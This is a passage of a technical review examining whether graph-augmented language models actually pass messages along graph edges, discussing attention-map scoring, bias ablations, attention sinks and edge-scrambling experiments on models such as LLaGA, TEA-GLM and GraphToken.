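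The model could also solve the task by message passing. In one layer, A's position would take in B's letter. In a later layer, the prompt node would read from A's position and find the other letter in the question there. Both solutions would give near-perfect accuracy, and Vajda's plot can't distinguish them because it leaves out the target node.

The plot might look the same under both solutions. Each head applies the same distance table to every pair of nodes, and each layer applies the same random-walk network. If training changes these parameters because they help the prompt node find the answer, the weights among the other nodes change too. The pattern in the plot could therefore be a by-product of the prompt node's lookup. A simple test would be to remove the biases among the lettered nodes while keeping those between the prompt node and the rest.

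### Following references through a graph

The needle-in-a-graph test, which Vajda added in the second version, is much harder to solve with a lookup. Each content node contains filler text from Wikipedia and a short record with the node's access code, a "Continue at" reference to the next node, and a reference to a decoy. The model has to give the access code of the node that is k "Continue at" references away from a named starting node. Both kinds of reference become unlabeled directed edges, so only the text shows which edge to follow.

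For comparison, Vajda trained Llama-3.2-1B on the same node texts as a flat sequence. These texts contain all the references, so the plain model could in principle reconstruct the graph. It did reasonably well with two references but poorly with four:

| References to follow | Nodes | Tokens per node | Plain model (%) | Graph Transformer Language Model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 512 | 84.2 | 100 |
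| 2 | 128 | 128 | 74.2 | 100 |
| 4 | 32 | 512 | 23.8 | 94.0 |
| 4 | 128 | 128 | 12.0 | 96.5 |

The plain model's numbers here are averages over three training runs. In the largest setting, with 128 nodes of 512 tokens each and four references, the Graph Transformer Language Model reached 98.0%, compared with 8.5% for the plain model's middle run. That input has about 64,000 tokens, four times the maximum training length.

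Vajda also calculated the accuracy of an oracle that uses only shortest-path distances. With 32 nodes and three references, it would get 15.6% right, whereas the model got 99%. The oracle would score low because about eight nodes lie three hops from the start, and distance alone can't distinguish them. The other biases contain more information than distances, but they don't include edge labels. Unless the generator placed decoys in some recognisable pattern, the model must have combined the graph with the text.

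This rules out the simplest lookup, at least for this task, but the model could still follow four references in several ways. In one of them, information travels along the edges. The starting node's position is first marked as current by information from the question node. The next node's position then becomes current by matching the reference in the text, and after four rounds the prompt node reads the code from the last node. This would be message passing in the strong sense, with the text determining which edges are used. The model's 16 layers are more than enough for these steps.

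Alternatively, a single position could follow the whole chain by reading the starting node's reference, finding the node with that identifier, and repeating from there. Information would then move from each content node to that position, never from one content node to the next. A model could also combine references, so that each node's vector includes the identifier two references ahead after one round and the one four ahead after the second. Following four references would then take two rounds instead of four. The accuracy figures are consistent with all of these mechanisms because they measure only the final answer.

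The plain model, which has no structural biases, shows a hint of relaying. Vajda placed the nodes on the correct path next to one another in the sequence, either in path order or in reverse. With two references, 128 nodes and 128 tokens per node, and the path in the middle of the sequence, the plain model got 80.0% right in path order and 45.0% in reverse. In path order, the causal mask lets each node's position read from the one before it, so information can move forward along the path, which it can't do in reverse order. The difference suggests that the plain model partly relies on this forward movement, though order could affect its accuracy in other ways.

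The same check can't show how the Graph Transformer Language Model works, because its design makes node order irrelevant. Its prediction was the same in 11,997 of 12,000 combinations of graph and ordering. These heads also differ from those in the clique experiment. For the needle test, Vajda trained both the biases and adapters, which are small additions to Llama's weight matrices, so training could change what information the heads move as well as where they read it from.

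A language model can answer multi-step questions accurately without graph-aware attention. In the first version, Vajda tested questions about family trees, such as the favourite city of a person's second-oldest grandson. The Graph Transformer Language Model got 84.7% right and a plain model that received the edges as text got 81.7%, a difference within the variation between training runs. The gap was larger on yes/no questions about synthetic company structures, at 76.0% against 58.1%, where guessing gives about 50%.

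### Removing the biases

GraphQA, a benchmark of questions about abstract graphs, provides the most direct measure of how much the biases contribute. Average accuracy across its tasks was 85.7% for the full model and 33.2% with all structural biases set to zero. Vajda uses two formats for these graphs. In the standard format, each node's text is only its identifier, so removing the biases removes all information about the edges and a large drop is unavoidable. In the other format, each edge is also a node, with a text such as "(3, 7)", so the text still contains some information about edges.

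The drop therefore shows that the model uses the biases, but not how its heads use them. On Cora, a citation network where the task is to classify papers, the biases made little difference. The model's F1 score, which combines missed and false classifications, was 91.3 with them and 90.2 without them. Even if some heads pass messages on Cora, they contribute little to the model's good result there.

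Vajda also removed each type of bias separately, using GraphQA's standard format. The results for five of the nine tasks were:

| Accuracy (%) | Full model | No shortest-path bias | No random-walk bias | No magnetic Laplacian bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting edges | 56.9 | 52.6 | 48.9 | 7.1 |
| Counting triangles | 30.9 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 20.2 |
| Listing a node's neighbours | 90.7 | 81.4 | 87.7 | 91.0 |
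| Reachability | 99.0 | 98.8 | 97.5 | 97.0 |
| Shortest path | 90.1 | 92.0 | 90.0 | 76.3 |

Performance on reachability, the task most similar to the clique experiment, hardly changed whichever bias was missing, as one would expect if each type of bias contains enough information about connectivity to replace the others. The result also means that the model doesn't need a head with Graphormer's distance-based neighbour filter to solve this task. But a head could build a similar filter from one-step walk probabilities, so this doesn't rule out neighbour averaging.

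The shortest-path result is more surprising, because the removed table is indexed by the shortest-path length, which is the answer to the question. Accuracy without the table was 92.0%, slightly higher than with it, though the difference is within the variation between runs. Removing the table probably did no harm because the walk probabilities also contain this length, as the smallest number of steps with a probability above zero. Removing the magnetic Laplacian bias lowered average accuracy to 76.3%, but the three runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.7 points.

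The shortest-path bias helped most with listing a node's neighbours, which requires only one hop. The biggest effect overall was on counting edges, where accuracy fell from 56.9% to 7.1% without the magnetic Laplacian bias. Removing a bias affects all 512 heads at once, so a large drop shows that some heads use that kind of information, but the drop could come from a few specialised heads or from small contributions by hundreds.

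## Comparing attention weights with the edges of the graph

Vajda judged one head's attention map by eye. A researcher can instead score every head's map against the edges of the graph, but this is uncommon even among researchers who treat attention maps as graphs. *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* (Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) reviews nine systems that predict one column of a data table from the others and also learn how strongly the columns interact. For eight of the nine, the only check on the learned interactions was a picture. On data generated from known graphs, existing systems recovered the edges at close to the random rate. Imposing the true graph improved the predictions.

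So training a model to predict well doesn't necessarily make its attention follow a graph, even where that would help. But these systems had to infer the graph from the data, whereas a graph-augmented language model receives it.

### Attention graphs

El and colleagues combine all of a model's attention maps into one attention graph. They average the maps of all heads in a layer and then, if there are two layers, multiply the averaged matrices:

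$$G_{ik} = \sum_j w^{(2)}_{ij}\, w^{(1)}_{jk}$$

The entry for nodes i and k is large if i attends in the second layer to nodes that attended to k in the first. To compare the matrix with the input graph, they choose a threshold that keeps about as many entries as the graph has edges. They then compute an F1 score, which is twice the number of kept entries that match edges, divided by the sum of the number of kept entries and the number of edges.

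They trained models with one or two layers and one or two heads per layer on seven datasets: two citation networks, two collections of Wikipedia articles and three of university webpages. Some models had a structural bias of 1 divided by the shortest-path distance, and others had no bias. These are the F1 scores (%) of the one-head models on four of the datasets:

| | Bias, 1 layer | Bias, 2 layers | No bias, 1 layer | No bias, 2 layers | Random entries |
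|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 46.8 | 36.6 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Chameleon (Wikipedia) | 51.0 | 28.3 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 0.70 |
| Squirrel (Wikipedia) | 84.1 | 49.2 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Texas (webpages) | 58.4 | 44.8 | 0.61 | 3.69 | 0.97 |

The last column gives the expected score from choosing entries at random, which is the number of edges divided by the number of entries in the matrix. Across all datasets and model sizes, F1 was between 28% and 86% with the bias and below 4% without it.

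Most scores for the models without the bias are near chance, but El and colleagues describe these models as receiving only the nodes' features, with nothing in their attention that depended on the graph. They could detect edges only where linked nodes have similar content. So this experiment can't show whether attention would follow the edges in a model that was given them.

The scores with the bias have the opposite problem. Suppose all nodes in the five-node graph have equal content scores, and unreachable nodes get a bias of 0. Leaving self-attention aside, A then gives B 43% of its attention, C 26%, and D and E 16% each. Across the whole graph, every true edge gets about 37% or more and every other pair 26% or less. A threshold of 0.3 would recover the graph perfectly without any training. (On a large graph the threshold would have to be finer than the steps of 0.001 that El and colleagues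 searched. Uniform attention over Squirrel's 5,201 nodes gives each pair only about 0.0002.)

A match between attention and edges may therefore come entirely from the bias, though in this case something else contributed too. With the bias alone, a neighbour's weight would be at most 2.7 times a non-neighbour's, so non-neighbours would get at least 0.37 times as much attention on average. In the trained models with the bias, they got at most 0.03 times as much. Either learned content scores widened the gap or the nodes attended heavily to themselves, which El and colleagues count as attention within the neighbourhood.

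### Why two-layer scores are hard to interpret

In models with the bias, F1 usually fell when El and colleagues added a second layer. They interpret the drop as a sign of more complex information flow, but plain neighbour averaging could also cause it. Two layers of averaging on the five-node graph give the pair A and C an entry of 0.17, although no edge joins them. If the graph also contained a hub with 100 neighbours, the hub's entry for a neighbour with no other links would be about 0.005. The threshold would then keep the false edge between A and C and might discard the hub's true edges, so a model that performs message passing perfectly can get a low score.

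Scoring each layer separately avoids this problem. Another option is to compare the product with the probabilities of two-step walks, which two rounds of averaging should produce. The product also omits the residual stream, which carries a node's vector to the next layer without attention. El and colleagues acknowledge that the product also ignores nonlinear steps between layers, and that merging heads may oversimplify what the heads do.

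Models with very different attention graphs can be about equally accurate. On the Wisconsin webpages, the one-layer, one-head model was 80% accurate with the bias and 81% without it, while the F1 scores were 58.1% and 1.5%. The test set had only about 75 pages, so a moderate difference in accuracy could have gone unnoticed. On Cora, the model was much more accurate with the bias (85%) than without it (69%).

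In the models without a bias, El and colleagues noticed a few "reference nodes" that all other nodes attended to. They hypothesize from the attention maps that the model classifies a node by comparing it with these references. But a node can attract attention without contributing much to the answer.

### Separating content from structure

In a model with structural bias, the score for nodes i and j is the sum of a content term $c_{ij}$, computed from the query and key, and a bias $b_{ij}$. Because the softmax uses exponentials, the weight is proportional to $e^{c_{ij}} e^{b_{ij}}$. *GraphiT* (2021) describes a similar form of attention as one similarity measure for content multiplied by another for position in the graph. For two nodes j and k that i can attend to, the denominator of the softmax cancels:

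$$\ln\frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ik}} = (c_{ij} - c_{ik}) + (b_{ij} - b_{ik})$$

If a neighbour gets 20 times the weight of a non-neighbour, the left side is ln 20, or about 3.0. If the neighbour's bias is 2.5 higher, the content term accounts for the remaining 0.5. Averaging the bias and content differences over many such pairs would show how much of a head's preference for neighbours comes from each.

In later layers, the content term isn't independent of the graph, because earlier heads may already have used their biases to move information along the edges. The first layer has no earlier heads, so the effects of content and biases can be separated there. In Vajda's clique experiment, for example, the letters are random, so any match between first-layer attention weights and the edges must come from the biases.

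Another approach is to remove structural signals one at a time. *What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?* (2026) uses a transformer built for this purpose. It has a mask that blocks attention between unlinked nodes, and a bias, a scaling factor and a gate that depend on the type of link. The scaling factor multiplies content and bias together, so the two no longer simply add. The gate changes the weights after the softmax, so a map recorded before the gate isn't the one the head uses.

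Scores also have an advantage over weights when graphs differ in size. The weights in each row add up to 1, so the average weight shrinks as the graph grows, even if the model treats each pair the same way. For this reason, *Attention Graphons* (Deberaldini Netto, Eliasof and Ruiz, 2026) compares scores to test whether a head's attention pattern stabilizes as graphs grow. Seven of the eight real datasets were consistent with stabilization. But the paper notes that nearly uniform attention can also pass the test, so stability is not evidence that a head follows edges.

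### Tracing a score to features

The content term can be split further. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, a paper from Anthropic, use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express an internal vector as a sum of a small number of features. A feature is a direction in the vector space that often has a recognisable meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". If the vector at position i is the sum of features $v_f$ with strengths $a_f$, and similarly at position j, the content score (ignoring its scaling) becomes

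$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{f,g} a_f\, a_g\; v_f^\top W_Q^\top W_K v_g + \text{remainder}$$

Each term measures how much a pair of features, one at the reading position and one at the source position, raises or lowers the score. The remainder contains constant terms and whatever the features don't capture.

In one example, Kamath and colleagues asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow. They found heads whose scores rose when the stated colour matched the fruit, and others whose scores rose when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads' queries moved their attention and changed the answer from yes to no.

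The same method could be used on a graph-augmented model, with the structural bias as one more term in the sum. If a later head's attention from C to B depended on a feature at B meaning "A is a neighbour", that would suggest that an earlier layer had delivered a message. If it depended only on the letters in the two nodes, the content term would provide no such evidence. However, the method explains only attention scores. A position's weight also depends on the scores of all competing positions, which Kamath and colleagues still have to inspect by hand.

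### Why a large weight can have little effect

Position j contributes $w_{ij} W_O v_j$ to a head's output at position i, so its contribution depends on more than the weight. A weight of 0.6 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on one of length 2. Contributions can also cancel. If a node has two neighbours with opposite value vectors, a head that gives each a weight of 0.5 outputs zero. If all nodes have the same value vector, the weights don't affect the output, because every set of weights gives the same average.

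Later layers must also use the information the head moved. Kamath and colleagues measure this with "head loadings", which multiply the attention weight by the strength of a source feature and by how strongly the head converts it into a given target feature. But changing one head's attention may have little effect if other heads compensate. To change some answers, Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3% and 10% of heads, but they needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads.

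Researchers have argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions since Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They found that, in text models with a single attention layer, weights often correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that choosing alternative weights separately for each example doesn't show that a trained model would have used them. They proposed comparing learned weights with uniform weights and with the weights from several training runs. Their reply defends attention weights as possible evidence about a prediction, but doesn't show that a weight measures influence.

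Attention to neighbours can still be related to correct answers. In an experiment in *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning*, a language model read a list of nodes with their labels and neighbours, and had to give the most common label among one node's neighbours. Attention was measured in one late layer, in the quarter of heads with the highest content scores. When the model answered wrongly, the neighbours' labels ranked lower in the last token's attention than when it answered correctly, even at similar distances in the prompt.

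That is a correlation, but adding a bias towards nearby nodes in the early layers also raised accuracy on Cora from 83.3% to 90.4%, so changing attention did change answers. However, the ranking concerns attention from the last token, where the model produces its answer. A high rank could also arise if the model looks up all the labels directly, without passing messages between nodes.

### Attention sinks in graph transformers

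Attention sinks are a common example of tokens or nodes that receive high weight but have little influence. In language models the sink is usually the first token, but a graph has no first node. *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?* (Bismuth, 2026) counts a node as a sink in a head if it receives more than 30% of the attention, averaged over all nodes. The sink rate is the largest share of heads in a layer that have the same sink.

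On molecules with about 23 atoms, the sink rate was 0.09 for GRIT and 0.42 for GraphGPS. It was at least 0.95 for small language models on text of the same length. GRIT is the graph transformer that introduced the random-walk probabilities used by the Graph Transformer Language Model, and GraphGPS combines message passing with ordinary dot-product attention. GRIT computes its attention scores with a function that barely responds to the length of a node's vector. When Bismuth replaced this function with a dot product, the sink rate rose to 0.68. Predictions also became much worse, but the rates differed similarly between two equally accurate models without graph structure, at 0.21 with GRIT's function and 0.53 with the dot product.

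Bismuth then removed all attention to the most-attended node and compared the resulting error with the error after removing attention to a random node. The ratio was 1.01 for GraphGPS and 1.22 for GRIT with a dot product, so their most-attended nodes mattered little more than others. For unmodified GRIT it was 2.06, but this number is uncertain (95% confidence interval ±0.79). It fell to 1.35 when the remaining weights were rescaled to add up to 1.

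El and colleagues' models without a bias also use dot products, so their reference nodes might be sinks with little effect on the classification. The same removal test could determine whether they are. The Graph Transformer Language Model adds its biases to a dot product too. A bounded bias of this kind didn't reduce sinks in Bismuth's experiments, so the model's heads are likely to have them. Sinks also occur in models that receive graphs as tokens.

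An attention sink makes an attention map harder to score. If the sink takes 95% of the weight, the neighbours can share at most 5%, even when each of them gets more weight than any other node. Leaving out the sink and rescaling the remaining weights shows this ranking, but exaggerates how much the head takes from the neighbours. A heavily attended token may also be useful, as in the construction where a head counts neighbours using a constant token.

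The total attention that each node receives is a poor substitute for the full attention map. The totals are equal when every node attends only to itself and no information moves between nodes, but they are also equal when every node attends equally to all nodes and information mixes completely. Symmetry can also force the totals to be equal, whatever the model has learned, as in a ring of identical atoms when the model treats indistinguishable nodes alike.

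### Baselines for a fair comparison

The simplest baseline is the score for random entries, as in the last column of the table above. It is too easy to beat if some nodes attract attention from everywhere and also have many neighbours. A stricter baseline is a shuffled graph in which every node keeps its number of neighbours. Repeatedly choosing two edges and swapping an endpoint of one with an endpoint of the other produces such a graph. In the five-node graph, replacing A–B and D–E with A–E and D–B leaves B with two neighbours and every other node with one. If a head's map matches the shuffled graph as well as the real one, the map reflects which nodes have many neighbours but not which nodes they are connected to.

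One can also give the shuffled graph to the model. A head that follows edges should then move A's attention from B to E. With structural bias, even untrained heads could do this, so the comparison must include them. For the Graph Transformer Language Model, the untrained heads would be the original Llama heads with the biases at their starting values, tested over several random starts. The difference between the trained and untrained heads' scores measures what training added.

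Text creates two more confounds. The first is distance, because most prompts place some neighbours close together and many language models attend more to nearby tokens. *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning* estimates that, with a common setting of rotary position encoding, each doubling of the distance between two tokens lowers their expected content score by about 7.5% of its original value. Neighbours and non-neighbours should therefore be compared at equal distances in the prompt. The Graph Transformer Language Model avoids this problem by restarting its position numbers in every node. It does not avoid the second confound, that nodes with more tokens can collect more weight. To control for this, one can give all nodes texts of equal length or report weight per token as well as per node.

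Finally, a study should report the scores of all heads. If 512 heads had independent, normally distributed scores and none of them followed the graph, the highest score would still be about three standard deviations above the mean. A single map picked for its clarity, like Vajda's, can't show how a typical head behaves. A researcher presenting a single head can select it on one set of graphs and report its score on another, next to the distribution of scores for all 512 heads.

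## Whether models that receive graphs as tokens use the edges

If a model's answers stay the same when the edges change, message passing can't explain those answers, even if the model's attention maps closely match the graph. Researchers can test whether a model uses the edges without inspecting its internals, by changing the edges and measuring accuracy. Most such tests concern models that receive the graph as tokens. On popular benchmarks, many of these models need the right nodes in the prompt but are almost as accurate when the connections between them are wrong.

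### How LLaGA, TEA-GLM and GraphToken build their tokens

*LLaGA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) represents a node by a sequence of tokens for the node and its surroundings. One of its templates samples ten neighbours of the central node, then ten neighbours of each of those, and fills any empty places with padding, so the tree always has 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 places. A text encoder turns each node's text into a vector, and the program appends numbers that identify the node's place in the tree. A trained projector then maps each vector to a token. The language model stays frozen.

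With two neighbours per hop instead of ten, the sequence for B in the five-node graph (with edges A–B, B–C and D–E) would be B, A, C, B, padding, B, padding. The model never receives a list of edges, so it has to learn that the fourth and fifth places belong to neighbours of the node in the second place. The causal mask also prevents the first B from reading A or C, which come later. Only the repeated copies of B and the text after the graph can read from both A and C.

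LLaGA's other template averages the neighbours' vectors in several rounds before the language model starts, and supplies one token per round. If A starts with 6 and every other node with 0, B's average after one round is 3, and C's after two rounds is also 3. A's value has then already reached C through B, so the attention heads don't need to pass messages.

In *LLMs as Zero-shot Graph Learners*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) leave message passing to a trained graph neural network. Their system, TEA-GLM, runs two layers of message passing and maps the output for the central node to a fixed number of tokens, which go into the prompt with the node's title. They leave out tokens for the other nodes because message passing has already collected enough information from them. When TEA-GLM classifies a node, the prompt therefore has tokens for only that node, and the attention heads cannot pass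 messages between nodes.

GraphToken, from *Let Your Graph Do the Talking* (Perozzi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024), also puts a graph neural network in front of a frozen language model. On GraphQA, the model received no description of the graph in words, but it gave the correct number of neighbours of a node in 96.2% of cases. A soft prompt, a set of trained vectors that is the same for every question, reached 9.8%. A language model can therefore get structural information from tokens when it has no other source.

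However, accuracy on the same task fell from 96.2% to 26.4% with a simpler encoder that averages over neighbours. The language model was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the encoder. In systems like this, an answer that depends on the edges is not evidence that attention heads pass messages.

### Scrambling the connections

Guan and colleagues ran the best-known scrambling test. They used LLaGA's approach with Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and sampled eight neighbours per hop. They then disrupted the tree in four ways:

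- They swapped the complete sets of children (second-hop nodes) between pairs of first-hop nodes.
- They exchanged random numbers of children between first-hop nodes.
- They shuffled nodes between the first and second hop.
- They replaced random nodes with unrelated ones.

The task was to classify the central node. These are the accuracies:

| | Intact | Children swapped | Children mixed | Hops shuffled | Nodes replaced |
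|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiCS | 0.786 | 0.785 | 0.791 | 0.767 | 0.708 |
| PubMed | 0.837 | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 0.449 | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.391 |
| Roman-Empire | 0.809 | 0.792 | 0.791 | 0.629 | 0.578 |

On WikiCS (a graph of linked Wikipedia pages) and PubMed (a citation network), it made no difference which second-hop node belonged to which neighbour. Guan and colleagues conclude that the models use connectivity poorly.

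That conclusion is a little too strong, because some forms of message passing would give the same result. Suppose a node has two neighbours, one whose children hold 1 and 3 and one whose children hold 5 and 7. The children's averages are 2 and 6, and the average of those is 4. If the two neighbours swap children, the result is still 4, so a model that carried out two rounds of plain averaging perfectly would show no change. Message passing with nonlinear steps between rounds can detect the swap, and Guan and colleagues report that graph neural networks as powerful as the Weisfeiler-Leman test got steadily worse as the disruption increased.

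The Amazon-Ratings result is the hardest to explain. Accuracy fell by five points when children were swapped, although the same nodes remained at each distance from the centre. Replacing nodes with unrelated ones lowered accuracy by less than one further point. If the model had treated the neighbours as an unordered set, the swap should not have changed accuracy. The model seems to have used some information about which nodes belonged together, though one dataset with accuracies below 45% is weak evidence for that.

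Results on the Roman-Empire dataset show that such models can depend heavily on a node's surroundings. Its nodes are words from a Wikipedia article and its edges join words that are adjacent or grammatically linked, so a word's neighbours help to determine its grammatical role. But most of the drop in performance came from moving nodes between hops or replacing them. The two disruptions that changed only the second-hop connections lowered performance by less than two points each. The model relied on which words were close to the central one, and their positions in the sequence could provide that information.

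Consistent with this, the node tokens attended to each other mainly according to position, with a sharp rise for the last nodes in the sequence, and the central node received less attention than others. Attention from the text to the nodes followed the graph more closely, with peaks at first-hop nodes. Training also increased the neighbours' attention to the central node on Roman-Empire and reduced it on the datasets where the model made little use of structure. But this attention carries information from the central node to its neighbours. To collect their information, the central node would have to attend to them, which the causal mask prevents for its first token. The text could instead attend to each relevant node directly.

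Other scrambling tests also give results that vary by dataset. *Graph Evidence Is Not Enough* separates the content of graph tokens from their organisation by comparing readable tokens, shuffled tokens and no graph tokens at all. *Graph Evidence Is Not Enough* (2026) reports these percentages of exactly correct answers:

| | Readable | Shuffled | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 52.0 | 51.3 | 19.5 |
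| GoodReads | 76.6 | 34.2 | 9.8 |
| DBLP | 34.0 | 6.0 | 15.0 |
| Biomedical | 57.8 | 52.7 | 57.1 |

On DBLP, shuffled graph tokens are worse than none. On PubMed, the model needs the tokens but not their original arrangement. A model can therefore gain over 30 points from graph tokens without using their arrangement, so comparing results with and without the graph can't replace a scrambling test.

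A small drop in accuracy also needs careful interpretation. *LLM as Graph Kernel* (2026) tested a method called RAMP on the citation network Citeseer. Accuracy was 74.83% with the correct graph, 74.41% with neighbours shuffled within each subgraph, 74.35% for a tuned model without any graph, and 73.11% when every node received another node's subgraph. The paper takes the last result as proof that the model reasons over graph structure, but irrelevant neighbours also bring irrelevant text, which could mislead a model that ignores edges. The correct graph raised accuracy by only about half a point over using no graph, so edges had little room to improve accuracy on this dataset.

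A better design changes the edges and the nodes separately. *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (2026) sets out a protocol that recomputes the graph token after randomly rewiring the edges while keeping the node features, after replacing the node features while keeping the edges, and after substituting the graph from another question. It also measures how similar the tokens for different graphs are. If they are nearly identical, they can help the model only as a fixed soft prompt would.

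### Attacks on the edges and changes to the question

GTEval, a 2026 evaluation of six graph-token models by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, used a harsher test. An algorithm searched for damaging edge changes and could make as many changes per node as the node had neighbours. On Cora, this reduced an ordinary graph neural network's score from 89.9% to 23.4% and LLaGA's from 87.5% to 48.7%. On PubMed, LLaGA fell from 92.1% to 60.3%, while TEA-GLM went from 79.5% to 79.2% and GraphGPT, another graph-token model, from 80.7% to 80.5%.

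LLaGA's large drop is compatible with the scrambling results because the two tests change different things. LLaGA uses the edges to decide which nodes enter the prompt, so an attack on the edges replaces useful neighbours with misleading ones. This would hurt even a model that treats the prompt as an unordered set. Guan and colleagues' first two disruptions kept the same nodes and changed only their arrangement. A model that uses the selected nodes but makes little use of their connections would produce both results.

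TEA-GLM and GraphGPT also receive the central node's text, which the attack doesn't change. Since TEA-GLM's tokens come from a graph neural network, the attack should have changed them, yet its answers hardly changed. This suggests TEA-GLM's answers on PubMed come mostly from information about the node itself. The comparison is less useful on the larger, 70-class version of Cora, where TEA-GLM was only 12% accurate before the attack.

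Wang, Zuo and colleagues found that removing the graph tokens from TEA-GLM made it significantly worse. In their tests, TEA-GLM also reached 84.8% on PubMed, compared with 76.8% for the same language model with a soft prompt. Both results could arise even if the citations contribute nothing. The prompt contains only a paper's title, while the graph neural network starts from an encoding of the paper's text, so the tokens could help by supplying more of the paper's own content.

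Most of GTEval changes the question and keeps the graph the same. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked for the least likely category, LLaGA still gave its original answer in about 98% of the Cora cases it had first answered correctly. When they replaced the task with a sentence about ducks organising a concert, over 99% of its answers still contained a category. LLaGA was behaving like a fixed classifier attached to the tokens. Further training on reworded questions and new category names helped LLaGA handle those changes but made it worse at the reversed and irrelevant questions.

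This test limits what one can infer from accuracy. A model that follows edges as a general procedure should be able to use the same graph to answer a different question, and LLaGA's high score on Cora is not evidence that it can. The test doesn't measure whether edges matter, since a fixed classifier can depend on them completely.

GTEval also found that graph tokens contain some information about edges. Graph neural networks trained on these tokens could predict links about as well as networks trained on the encoder's output, and better than networks given random features. But linked papers often have similar topics, so the text in the tokens might be enough to predict links. The language models attended to graph tokens in early, middle and late layers, including in GraphGPT, whose answers barely changed under attack.

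### Taking the edges away

If edges matter, a model without them should do worse. Chen and colleagues trained a version of LLaGA that received only the central node. On Cora, its accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 87.6% for the tree template and 89.3% for the averaging template. On PubMed, all three were between 94.6% and 95.1%. The gap was larger for link prediction on PubMed, where the version with only the two nodes in question reached 78.2% and the tree template reached 92.4%.

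The neighbours clearly help with link prediction, but their arrangement may not. In *When Structure Doesn't Help*, Xu, You and Ma (2025) replaced LLaGA's tree and its position numbers with an unordered sample of direct neighbours. On PubMed link prediction, this version was 91.0% accurate, against 88.3% for the tree in their own training runs. It was also better at classifying nodes, averaging 74.5% over six datasets against the tree's 69.5%. Giving the model only the central node raised that average to 75.3%.

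They also replaced GraphToken's graph neural network with a network that processes each node separately and receives no edges. Average node classification accuracy rose from 67.5% to 76.3%, and the two versions performed about equally on link prediction. A model can therefore score well on these benchmarks without message passing in either the encoder or the language model.

These results don't show that the edges contain nothing useful. In Xu, You and Ma's experiments on Roman-Empire, LLaGA was 48.6% accurate with its tree template and 62.2% accurate with the central node alone. Guan and colleagues got 80.9% on the same dataset with intact trees and 57.8% with replaced nodes. The settings differed, but the 80.9% score suggests that the neighbours can add a lot and that Xu, You and Ma's tree model had trained badly. GraphToken's results on Roman-Empire were unstable too, with a standard deviation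 of 18 points for one graph network. Results from an architecture that fails to train are weak evidence about what a successfully trained one would use.

Petkar, K and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?*, compared graph-token models with language models that received only the node's text and a soft prompt. The table gives their accuracies (%) for a graph neural network called GraphSAGE and for two versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

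| | GraphSAGE alone | GraphToken | Text and soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers (products) | 93.1 | 76.1 | 74.3 |
| Photo (products) | 96.5 | 76.6 | 74.9 |
| History (books) | 83.2 | 85.9 | 85.0 |
| Arxiv (citations) | 73.0 | 75.5 | 76.0 |
| Cora (citations) | 87.3 | 86.7 | 28.7 |
| CiteSeer (citations) | 72.3 | 53.2 | 18.2 |

On the first four datasets, adding graph tokens to the text raised the score by at most two points. On Computers and Photo, the graph neural network did far better than either language model, so the graph contained useful information that GraphToken did not use.

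On Cora, the soft prompt scored only about 29%, against 87%. Petkar and colleagues conclude that Cora requires graph structure as well as text, but other results contradict this. In GTEval, GPT-3.5 classified 67% of Cora papers correctly from their text without any training on the task, and LLaGA reached 84.5% from the central node alone. The 29% more likely reflects a problem with the soft-prompted model or its training than a lack of information in the text.

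Their probe is more informative. They trained a linear classifier directly on the graph tokens, without the language model, and it nearly matched the full model on Cora and CiteSeer, so the category was already easy to predict from the tokens before the language model processed them. This doesn't prove that the language model did nothing further, but it leaves little of the full model's performance on these two datasets to attribute to the attention heads.

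### CLEGR

Because papers' texts reveal so much about their categories, Petkar and colleagues built CLEGR, a benchmark of invented subway maps. Each map has about 27 stations on average, and the stations have properties such as size, cleanliness and music. Some questions ask for a single fact, such as the music played at a station. Others require reasoning over the graph, such as finding the length of the shortest route between two stations that avoids dirty ones. The names and properties are random, so a model can't answer from prior knowledge.

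The graph-token models did very well on facts, but on reasoning they were no better than language models with a soft prompt. The same was true on maps almost three times as large and for models transferred from subways to computer networks.

Every model in this experiment, including the soft-prompted ones, also received the graph written out as text, so the comparison measures what the tokens add to a complete description. They added almost nothing. This doesn't prove that the models can't follow edges, because the comparison didn't test whether they follow edges in the text. The encoder also pooled all station vectors into a single vector, which makes individual connections hard to recover. GraphToken's results on GraphQA, where the tokens were the only source of information about the graph, show that tokens can be useful when the text doesn't already contain the same information.

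Unlike citation networks, CLEGR lets a program compute the new correct answer to a route question after a researcher rewires the subway map. The researcher can then check whether the model gives that answer, instead of only measuring how far its accuracy falls.

### Graph sink tokens

Large activations are no better than attention as a sign that a token matters. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Graph Tokens Sink*, looked for graph tokens with extremely large values in a few entries of their internal vectors. They call these graph sink tokens. In LLaGA, the two most extreme sink tokens were always padding, and the central node was never a sink.

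They then removed the two most extreme tokens, or two random tokens that were not sinks, and measured accuracy (%) on node classification:

| | Intact | Two top sinks removed | Two random others removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA, Cora | 88.4 | 88.0 | 80.5 |
| LLaGA, PubMed | 94.6 | 95.0 | 89.2 |
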